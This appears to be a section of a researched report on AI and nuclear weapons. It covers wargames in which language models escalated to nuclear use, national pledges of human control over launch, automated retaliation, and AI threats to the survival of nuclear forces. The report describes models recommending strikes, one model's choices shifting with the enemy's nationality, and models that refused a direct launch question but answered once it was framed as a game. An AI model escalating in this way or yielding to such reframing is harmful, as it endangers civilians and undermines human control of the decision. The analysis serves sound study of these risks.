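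Part of the gap between 1.9% and 95% comes from what each study counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so two players made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − (1 − 0.019)^32 ≈ 46%.

Choices within a game are not independent, but the calculation shows how a low rate per answer can become a high rate per game. It leaves about half of the gap unexplained, and the design of Payne's game probably accounts for much of that half.

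### From a game to a real crisis

Anyone who treats these results as evidence of danger is relying on four assumptions:

- The models that armed forces use behave like the ones in the tests.
- A game brings out the same behaviour as a crisis.
- A model's advice changes what leaders decide.
- Leaders without that advice would act less dangerously.

#### Are these the models that armed forces use?

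Armed forces use models from the same companies. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during its raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and that xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Neither case concerns nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, says that major powers already use AI in wargames but that its role in real military decisions remains uncertain.

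Results for one model are a poor guide to how another will behave. When Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs on the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs differed by more than chance would explain. Individual models were also inconsistent. When asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, they gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts.

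The models' advice also varies with the countries involved and the language used. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in English and Japanese, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal blog test of newer models, asked them whether to destroy a missile battery when doing so would save 1,000 civilians and kill 1,000 on the enemy side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The test did not find this pattern in Opus 5.5, a model from the same company and generation.

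Payne's results can't predict how a particular language model would behave as a military adviser, especially one with classified documents and its own instructions. This is not very reassuring, because a good result would not carry over to the model's next version either.

#### Does the game resemble a crisis?

The scoring in Payne's game favoured escalation. If one player chose step *x* and the other step *y*, territory moved towards the player on the higher step, roughly in proportion to *x* − *y*, so a higher *x* won more ground whatever the opponent did. Fighting did wear down both sides' forces, and nuclear moves risked accidents, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Another rule made nuclear use still more attractive. Until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counted as 350 instead of 850, so a player could bring its threats up to full value by firing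 a tactical weapon first. The models never received these numbers, but they did receive the amount of ground won or lost each turn.

Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. The first-strike briefing said that success required "decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival briefing said that the leader must consider all options. A model that escalates after reading such a briefing may simply be following its instructions.

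The rules only partly explain how the models played. GPT-5.2 played under the same scoring as Claude, yet it held back in open-ended games even as it lost ground. The models had different tendencies, and the rules rewarded some of them.

The deadline effect is also hard to interpret, because Payne gave deadlines to some scenarios and not to others and so could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, while two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the state's survival. The best evidence for a separate effect is the scenario about mineral rights, where survival was not at stake and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons as time ran out. A missile alarm gives a president less time to think, but these deadlines only marked the model's last chance to win. GPT-5.2 reasoned in the minerals game that there was "no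 future turn to recover". A real crisis seldom has a date on which whoever holds more land takes everything, though a leader facing imminent defeat may feel similar pressure.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used a looser game, in which two AI players with a border dispute set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They avoided war, despite some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the objective matters more than the model's general tendencies, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design was responsible for the results. The study is still a useful warning that a staff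 officer who asks a model how to win a crisis may get different advice from one who asks how to end it.

Framing a question as a game can also change whether a model answers it. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when he presented the same choice as a move in an academic game. A model advising in a real crisis might therefore refuse to answer, or its users might rephrase the question until it answered.

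#### Would leaders follow the advice?

Payne's models played the leaders rather than advising them, and their choices took effect at once. The benchmark asks for recommendations, but no leader reads them and decides. Neither study measured how much a person's choice changes after hearing from the model, which is what matters most for decision support.

Automation bias is one reason to expect a model's advice to have some effect on a leader's decisions, and Zhao adds that military planners will have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is very short. But a president also hears from generals, diplomats and intelligence chiefs, who may disagree with the model or with one another. A direct test would give teams of experienced officials the same crisis, some with a model adviser and some without, and compare what they did. To see whether bad advice affects decisions, the researchers would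 also have to make the adviser more aggressive for some teams. League and Dawson want AI in wargames for a related reason, to see how decision-making that includes it holds up under stress. Whether the leader still controls the decision is a separate question, even if the advice proves influential.

#### Would people do otherwise?

No human played Payne's game, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under its rules. Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but notes that the record is short and may partly reflect luck. If there have been ten crises as severe as those in the game, all without nuclear use, the true rate of use could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is far below the models' rate of 95%, so either the models differ from real leaders or the game differs from real crises.

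*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts playing the same wargame, about a confrontation between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on which model was playing and on whether it had to simulate a discussion among the players or simply state the team's actions. Payne's summary of the study, that the models were significantly more aggressive, therefore makes the result sound more uniform than it was. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences.

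Human players are also an imperfect standard for judging models. League and Dawson note that wargames give people a strong bias towards action that they don't have in real life. Experts who know that nobody will die may take risks that they would refuse in office. Comparing models with people in the same game can show whether the models play more aggressively, but not how either would behave in a real crisis.

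### Models as a way to explore escalation

Leo Keay, who studies American nuclear strategy, accepts that Payne's abstract scenarios reveal little about real escalation, but thinks better simulations would be valuable. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, he argues that nuclear strategists have very few real crises to learn from, and that models can play through hundreds of versions of a crisis. The aim is to find routes to nuclear use that planners had not considered, and a model can help with this without predicting what will happen.

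Keay supplies a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, and has it weigh escalation against restraint. One of his scenarios is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. In his simulations, sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their own survival was in doubt. The strikes were usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. He reports that exercises with human players also suggested that the danger is greatest at the point of regional defeat.

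That agreement is encouraging but is a weak test, because he included lessons from wargames in what he gave the model. A stronger test would be to withhold the results of some human games from the model, run it on the same scenarios and compare the results. Payne also says that AI simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning, and League and Dawson want to calibrate the games as well as the players. Calibration for rare events such as nuclear use would take many human games, which are slow and expensive to run.

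Until someone does that work, these models may be riskier in military exercises than in research. A researcher can discard a strange result or run the game again with different rules. An officer who trains for years against a simulated enemy that never proposes a ceasefire or admits to an accident may expect the same of a real enemy.

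## What human control over nuclear launch means

A president who gives a launch order after a language model has filtered the intelligence and drafted the options has still, in one sense, made the decision. Governments promise to keep nuclear weapons under "human control", but the phrase covers three different requirements:

- a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons;
- a person carries out the order;
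- the people who decide and carry out the order have enough information and time to refuse.

Full human control means all three, but people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, complains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people misstate the principle as "no AI in NC3". He wants AI throughout the warning system and would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that automated launch is relatively easy to prohibit. He worries more about AI in intelligence work and conventional weapons, and about general-purpose chatbots, because a leader may not know that AI has shaped the briefing.

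### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership.
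3. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

On this description, Perimeter was only semi-automatic because a person had to take the last step, although popular accounts often present it as a machine that would fire by itself.

Much less is known about Perimeter's present state. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may be active in some form. Outsiders do not know whether Russia has automated more of it since the Cold War, or how much freedom the official in the bunker has. If his orders are to launch as soon as he receives the authority, without waiting to look for other evidence, he is carrying out someone else's earlier decision rather than making his own.

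Either way, he would know only that something had exploded and that Moscow was not answering. An accident with a Soviet warhead could produce the same two signals if it also damaged communications, and so could a small strike that cut the cables but left the leaders alive. Perimeter kept a person in the launch sequence but gave him little basis for refusing to launch.

### Authority given in advance

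Any state that fears losing its leaders has to decide who can act in their place, whether or not it uses computers. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. British prime ministers write sealed letters with instructions for submarine commanders to follow if an attack destroys the government.

Under these arrangements, the leader sets a rule, perhaps years ahead, and someone else later judges whether the situation fits it. A submarine commander who hears nothing from London can look for other explanations, such as a broken radio, before opening the letter. A program doing the same job would check only the conditions its designers had thought of.

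An officer with delegated launch authority may launch when the leader would not have wanted it. Replacing officers with software would remove the risk of disobedience, but there would be no officer to notice when a rule had produced an absurd result. Whether software is the better choice depends on whether one expects more trouble from rogue commanders or from unforeseen circumstances. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 suggest that unforeseen circumstances are common, and Stanislav Petrov's decision not to report one of those alarms as real shows how human judgment can help.

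Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk discussion, doubts that any of this matters much by the time a surviving colonel is choosing targets, since the catastrophe has already happened. He would rather ask whether AI reduces the chance of a mistake in peacetime or early in a crisis. His point about priorities is fair, but advance delegation still matters because a leader arranges it in peacetime, and an error in the rule could start a war.

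### One option, or three minutes

Suppose a model compares 20 possible responses to an attack and the staff brief the president only on the one it ranks first. The president decides and the crews carry out the order, so both requirements are met. Refusing is harder, because the president has no alternative to choose unless somebody has included "do not launch" as an option in the briefing.

There is some evidence that the options people are given affect what they choose. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* summarises research in which people had to make nuclear decisions. Many chose "no launch" when it was an explicit option, but without it most chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy about it. The participants were ordinary citizens, and a president with experienced advisers might be quicker to ask about options that weren't listed.

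Human staff can narrow a leader's choices in the same way, and the American book of prepared strikes already does so to some extent. But a president can ask an officer why he rejected the other 19 responses. A model can also give reasons, but they may not be the ones that determined its ranking. Shanahan thinks leaders must know what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. A president who knew this would at least know to ask why the other responses were rejected.

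Even with a full set of options, a president might have only three minutes to choose, the figure some experts give for an attack with very fast missiles. In the false alarm of November 1979, leaders took six minutes to dismiss the warning, so a president with a three-minute deadline would have had to choose before learning that it was false. A better briefing would help a little, but it could not make the radar data arrive sooner.

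The leader can still refuse by letting the deadline pass, but the risk of doing so depends on the state's forces. A president with submarines at sea loses little by waiting, whereas a leader who relies on a few vulnerable missiles on land may lose them. Even if two states installed the same software and made the same promises, one leader could therefore have much more control than the other.

### What governments have promised

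The promises are recent. In 2021, a US commission on AI and national security recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the government say something similar, and he remembers defence officials wondering why anyone would let AI make that decision.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted by ChinaTalk, said the United States would "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment".

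Later that year the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to the UN on responsible nuclear practices. In it, as quoted by Shanahan, they promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions ...". The paper describes this promise as long-standing policy and does not mention AI.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they also affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. Pranay Vaddi, who then oversaw arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the statement was much narrower than the American one and that he would not call it an agreement. He still counts it as a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

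In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, until states eliminate those weapons.

| Commitment | Who decides | Who carries out the order | Information for the decision | Time to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human in the loop | A human in the loop | A human in the loop for "critical" actions | Not mentioned |
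| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control | Human control | Human control of "critical" actions | Not mentioned |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Human control of the whole command system | Same | Same | Not mentioned |

Summaries often overstate the scope of the Biden–Xi sentence. Shanahan, for example, describes it as covering the authorisation or execution of a launch, but the sentence mentions only the decision. A system that launched missiles automatically after a president's order would be consistent with the sentence.

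The 2022 promises go further because they include the word "informing", but how much further depends on what counts as a critical action. If a model summarises 200 intelligence reports, the promises might require a person to check the summary against the reports, or only to read the summary. Neither text specifies which, and the two interpretations would lead to very different systems.

Governments have also dropped such language when it proved inconvenient. Shanahan notes that a draft of an American-led declaration on responsible military AI contained almost the same promise as the 2022 working paper. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

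Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reports on confidential discussions among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. She found that all five states accept the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but it is unclear how far they agree on what it means. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has made no public commitment like those of the other four, so Saltini's finding is better evidence of what Russian experts accept than of what the Russian government has promised.

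### The United Nations votes

Mexico introduced the General Assembly resolution in October 2025. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record, its delegate stresses that the text would create no new mechanism or process. Even so, the vote on 1 December was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents:

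- six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea;
- three others: Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

Three of the opponents had themselves promised human control in 2022. They must therefore have objected to this text or to the UN as the place for it, since they can hardly have been voting for automated launch.

The clearest recorded American objection was to a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The same fear may explain the American vote on the nuclear text, but it does not explain what Britain and France did, since neither opposed the companion resolution or abstained on it.

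The wording suggests a narrower objection, though this is an inference from the two texts. Britain and France had promised human control of actions "critical" to a nuclear decision, whereas the resolution demanded it over command systems as a whole, which already contain a great deal of automation. The three Western nuclear powers jointly explained their vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and Russia explained its own, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

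North Korea told the committee that no resolution there should question its nuclear status. It was speaking about other drafts, but the argument would apply to this one too. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives it a further reason to oppose this draft, because the law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify that a machine would launch the strike, and "automatically" may mean only that officers would follow a plan made in advance. That would make it another case of delegated authority, and a worrying one, because the strike could be triggered before the command system had been destroyed.

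India, Pakistan and China did not vote against the resolution. India's published doctrine of 2003 allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation, but does not cover what AI may do before that decision. In remarks that also addressed other drafts, Pakistan told the committee that its weapons exist solely to deter aggression, and complained that humanitarian approaches to disarmament ignore the security of states that rely on nuclear weapons. These remarks suggest that Pakistan would judge any limit on AI by whether India accepted the same one.

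Diplomacy in 2026 has not brought the nuclear states closer to a common text. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, and that the UN disarmament committee noted this failure in October when it adopted a general resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons.

On 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference with a declaration warning that AI in nuclear command and early warning could increase the risks. The declaration called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine of those states stayed away. The declaration is useful mainly as a sign of what the states without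 nuclear weapons want. It also names early warning, which the earlier commitments cover only indirectly.

### The case for automated retaliation

Very few scholars want to automate nuclear launch. Their argument still deserves an answer, because it starts from a real weakness in deterrence.

An enemy who cannot destroy all of a state's weapons may try to kill the people who can order their use. In the simple model of a first strike, a leader gains by striking first when *p* > *B*/*A*, where *B* is the damage that the victim's surviving weapons would do. Now let *r* be the chance that anyone is left to order retaliation. The expected damage from retaliation falls to *rB*, and striking first looks better when

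*p* > *rB*/*A*.

If *B* is nearly as large as *A* but *r* is only 0.3, a suspicion of about 30% is enough. Automated retaliation would push *r* back towards 1. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs such a system, because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less and less time to respond.

Perimeter suggests another possible benefit, which is less pressure to launch on a false alarm. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later said that it was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which fits this purpose better than deterrence, because a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

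Both benefits depend on a state having no better way to keep *r* high. Submarines at sea, airborne command posts and clear rules of succession all help, without leaving the launch decision to a computer. The case for automation is strongest for a state with a small or vulnerable force, but such a state is also likely to have the fewest sensors to check a warning.

Automation could also help an aggressor make its threats believable. Threatening a nuclear-armed state is hard because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation, so the target may assume a bluff. Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch to a computer works the same way, because a program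 will carry out its instructions even when that is suicidal.

### Testing whether automated threats work

Schwartz and Horowitz put this idea to British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) in three survey experiments. The scenario was set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. In it, Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

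In one version of the scenario, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, he announced that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Western intelligence confirmed that the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether they would support British involvement.

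| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions shown to each person | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | None (about 39% for both) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
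| Effect on the estimated chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant effect |

In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat Putin controlled. Overall support for defying him was between 42% and 47%, so automation made some people more cautious but did not produce a general wish to give in. The second experiment dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which Schwartz and Horowitz had thought might exaggerate the effect. Without it, the evidence that people would back down was weaker.

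The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not think it more likely to end in nuclear use. According to the theory, people back down because they find an automated threat more credible, so the MPs behaved as predicted but apparently for another reason. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

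The survey's design may also explain the effect. Each MP saw both versions, which made the difference between them obvious and may have prompted some to give different answers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this kind of design usually works, but a nine-point effect among 117 MPs is a difference of only about ten people. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article by the same researchers, is less careful about these differences. It says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but it does not separate the MPs from the public, and no single group showed both effects consistently. Together, the three experiments support the modest claim that automation might strengthen a threat somewhat in a crisis like this one.

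Participants also knew for certain that the system was on. A real government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing about the machine as well as the weapons, and that doubt might weaken the threat. But the automated threat provoked less backlash in the experiments than Schwartz and Horowitz expected. In the public samples, automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or reduce support for British nuclear disarmament. This may be because any nuclear threat from Russia alarmed people, which left little room for automation to change their opinions.

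### Accidents, irreversibility and imitation

An automated system launches when its sensors say so, which makes every false alarm a possible war. The warning example used earlier assumed that satellites alone raise a false alarm on 0.1% of days. If a leader switched on automated launch for a 30-day crisis, and it relied on those satellites, the chance of a mistaken launch would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^30 ≈ 3%.

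Requiring confirmation from an independent radar would cut this to about 0.003%. If one model processed both kinds of data and repeated half of its mistakes, the figure would be about 1.5%. These inputs are illustrative, but the difference shows that the system's safety would depend on how independent the two checks' errors are, which is very hard to establish from outside and not easy from inside.

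Automation makes a state safer only if it prevents more attacks than it causes. Suppose a government believes that automated retaliation would reduce the chance of an attack on its leaders by one in a thousand each year. It would then need to know that the yearly chance of a mistaken launch was lower than that. By the usual rule of thumb for rare failures, 95% confidence would require about 3,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. Simulations could supply only some of the missing experience. Hacking could also cause a mistaken launch, since a third party might try to start a war between its enemies.

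Other automated systems have failed in ways that their owners did not foresee. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the flight-control software that caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the automated trading that wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes during the "flash crash" of 2010. The market recovered, but nothing could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

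An override would help with a purely defensive system, but it defeats the purpose of a coercive threat. If Putin can switch the system off, NATO has reason to think he will do so before it destroys his own country, and the threat is little more credible than an ordinary one. If he can't, he also can't stop it when a sensor fails, when the other side has agreed to withdraw but some of its aircraft are still in the air, or when he changes his mind. An automated threat is more credible because no one can refuse to carry it out, and the ability to refuse is the part of human control that official promises cover least.

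If automation helped one state to get its way, its rivals would have a reason to copy it, and the advantage would disappear once neither side could back down. Two automated systems would also be more dangerous together than the sum of their separate faults, because if one launched by mistake, the other would detect a real attack and answer it. Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. A government that believes its opponent has automated retaliation may put its own forces on higher alert without waiting to find out whether the system exists.

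## AI and the survival of nuclear forces under attack

A rival's AI can make a state less secure even if the state keeps AI out of its own launch decisions. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images, picks submarines out of ocean noise or breaks into communications networks could lower *B*, the damage that the state's surviving weapons would do after a first strike, even if that software works entirely outside the rival's nuclear command system.

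In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy the other side's weapons, cut them off from the people who order their use, or shoot down whatever is fired in return.

### How good a disarming strike must be

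Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability *k*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *k*^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

To be 99% sure of destroying all the launchers, the attacker would need *k* to be about 0.9999. *k* is the combined probability of finding a launcher, following it until a weapon arrives, and the weapon working. If each of those three steps succeeds 99% of the time, *k* is about 0.97 and the chance of destroying every launcher is only 5%.

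Small forces are much more vulnerable. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and may have only one at sea. If the others were destroyed in port, an attacker with a 90% chance of sinking the one at sea would have the same chance of disarming Britain.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but if the same software tracks every launcher, a decoy that fools it in one place can fool it everywhere. Suppose *k* is 0.999 in normal conditions, but there is a 10% chance that the enemy has a trick that would save half its launchers. The chance of destroying every launcher drops from 90% to 81%, and if the trick works, about 50 launchers survive. Even perfect tracking in normal conditions would only raise the chance to 90%.

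Shared errors can also help the attacker. If the average chance of destroying each launcher is 0.99 but all the failures happen together, the attacker destroys every launcher 99% of the time and none the other 1%. The attacker therefore can't infer much about its chance of destroying every launcher from the success rate for individual launchers unless it also knows why the failures happen.

Even that success rate may be wrong. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an experimental US Air Force program to recognise missile targets. Its developers had trained it on a single missile seen at a slant. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost overhead, it was right 25% of the time but reported 90% success. If a tracker made the same mistake about 100 launchers, a leader who attacked expecting ten to survive would face 75.

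### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large lorries that can leave their bases and hide. The American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but there are now far more satellites, and software can sort through the data they collect.

Every type of sensor has gaps. Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that places on land have both for about 30% of hours. They checked the weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at once for less than 1% of 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud and can pick out moving vehicles, but slow ones are hard to distinguish from the ground. Satellites that detect radio signals can locate a launcher only when its crew transmits.

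AI could combine these partial views. An optical satellite might photograph a launcher leaving its garrison, a radar might detect a vehicle on one of three roads 20 minutes later, and a radio receiver might pick up a short transmission nearby. The software would have to determine whether all three detections came from the same launcher, and do this for every launcher at once. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can read. States also parade their launchers in public, which provides pictures for training a classifier.

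In most unclassified studies, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker bombards the area where the launcher must be with nuclear warheads, so it doesn't need an exact position. A launcher moving at 60 km/h can travel *t* kilometres in *t* minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of up to π*t*² square kilometres. That area is about 2,800 square kilometres if the last sighting was 30 minutes before the warheads arrive, and about 310 if it was 10 minutes before. Roads and terrain reduce both figures. Faster processing therefore greatly reduces the number of warheads needed, but doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area.

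Continuous tracking has so far been too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to build and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have watched fast-moving targets in a given area at most 67% of the time. Satellites have since become much cheaper, and the Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each extra satellite in the 2007 study would have cost about $1 billion, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that small radars like ICEYE's survey ground about 100 times more slowly. A hundred small satellites would therefore cover about as much ground as one large one, for $0.5–1 billion. Their main advantage is that they would pass overhead far more often.

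A state hiding its mobile missiles has cheap ways to respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, and hundreds of thousands of these lorries used its roads. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 lorries would add 2,000 false targets. Crews can also put nets over roads, move in short bursts under cloud, or use hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. In wartime the state could also attack the satellites.

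MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier studies underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track by assuming that crews would operate them badly. However, an attacker with enough warheads can partly make up for poor tracking. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, was less confident about the survival of China's DF-31. He doubted that American space radar could follow it persistently, but thought the American arsenal was so large that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed.

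### Finding submarines

Radio waves, including radar, hardly penetrate seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, and active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Navies can also look for the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field and, in some conditions, a faint wake on the surface.

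AI could combine many of these weak signals. If *n* sensors record the same faint sound, each with its own random noise, averaging the recordings makes the sound √*n* times stronger relative to the noise. A hundred sensors therefore give a tenfold improvement. But if a new submarine's sound waves have only a tenth of the amplitude, the navy needs a hundred times as many sensors to detect it as well as before. Averaging also removes less of the noise from a storm or a passing tanker, because it affects many sensors together.

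Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that signal processing cannot generally make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. Passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking, and nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. An enemy could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to lure the hunters away.

Whether a submarine's wake can be detected depends heavily on the submarine's speed and depth. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that large numbers of radar satellites could detect wakes, laser satellites could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Fetter and Sankaran agree that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10–20 centimetres, but a radar satellite could detect these only if its operators already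 knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves, and missile submarines have good reason to go slow and deep because they need to stay hidden.

Drones are the more serious part of Pimpale's proposal, because an attacker must follow a submarine as well as find it. Winter-Levy thinks covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most have limited endurance and communications range.

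Cote (2019) stresses that geography makes some submarines much safer than others. American missile submarines can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and must pass near American allies to reach the open sea, so they usually patrol close to home in protected waters called bastions. Stefanick expects new sensors and drones to help the defenders of these bastions first, because equipment is easier to install and maintain near home. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them with, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

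China is working on Transparent Ocean, a network of sensors from the seabed to space. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe it as covering the western Pacific. The network could endanger American attack submarines that have to operate there, but American missile submarines can keep away.

Longer-term forecasts differ. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) judged that the oceans would likely become transparent by the 2050s and warned that hiding missile submarines might become impossible. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually, and he considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. His forecast is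 the better guide for planning because he assessed specific technologies, though he can't rule out one that nobody has thought of yet.

Gradual improvement can still give one side a temporary advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy notes that even then, the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

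### Attacks on nuclear command

An attacker could try to block the launch order rather than destroy the missiles. A cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) might disable warning sensors, corrupt data or block messages. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken NC3, and the hardest to assess from outside. AI can already find software flaws, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. He doubts that an attacker could take over a launch system outright, but expects such attacks to cause delay and confusion. That could be enough to keep silo-based missiles from launching in time, since they may have only minutes to do so.

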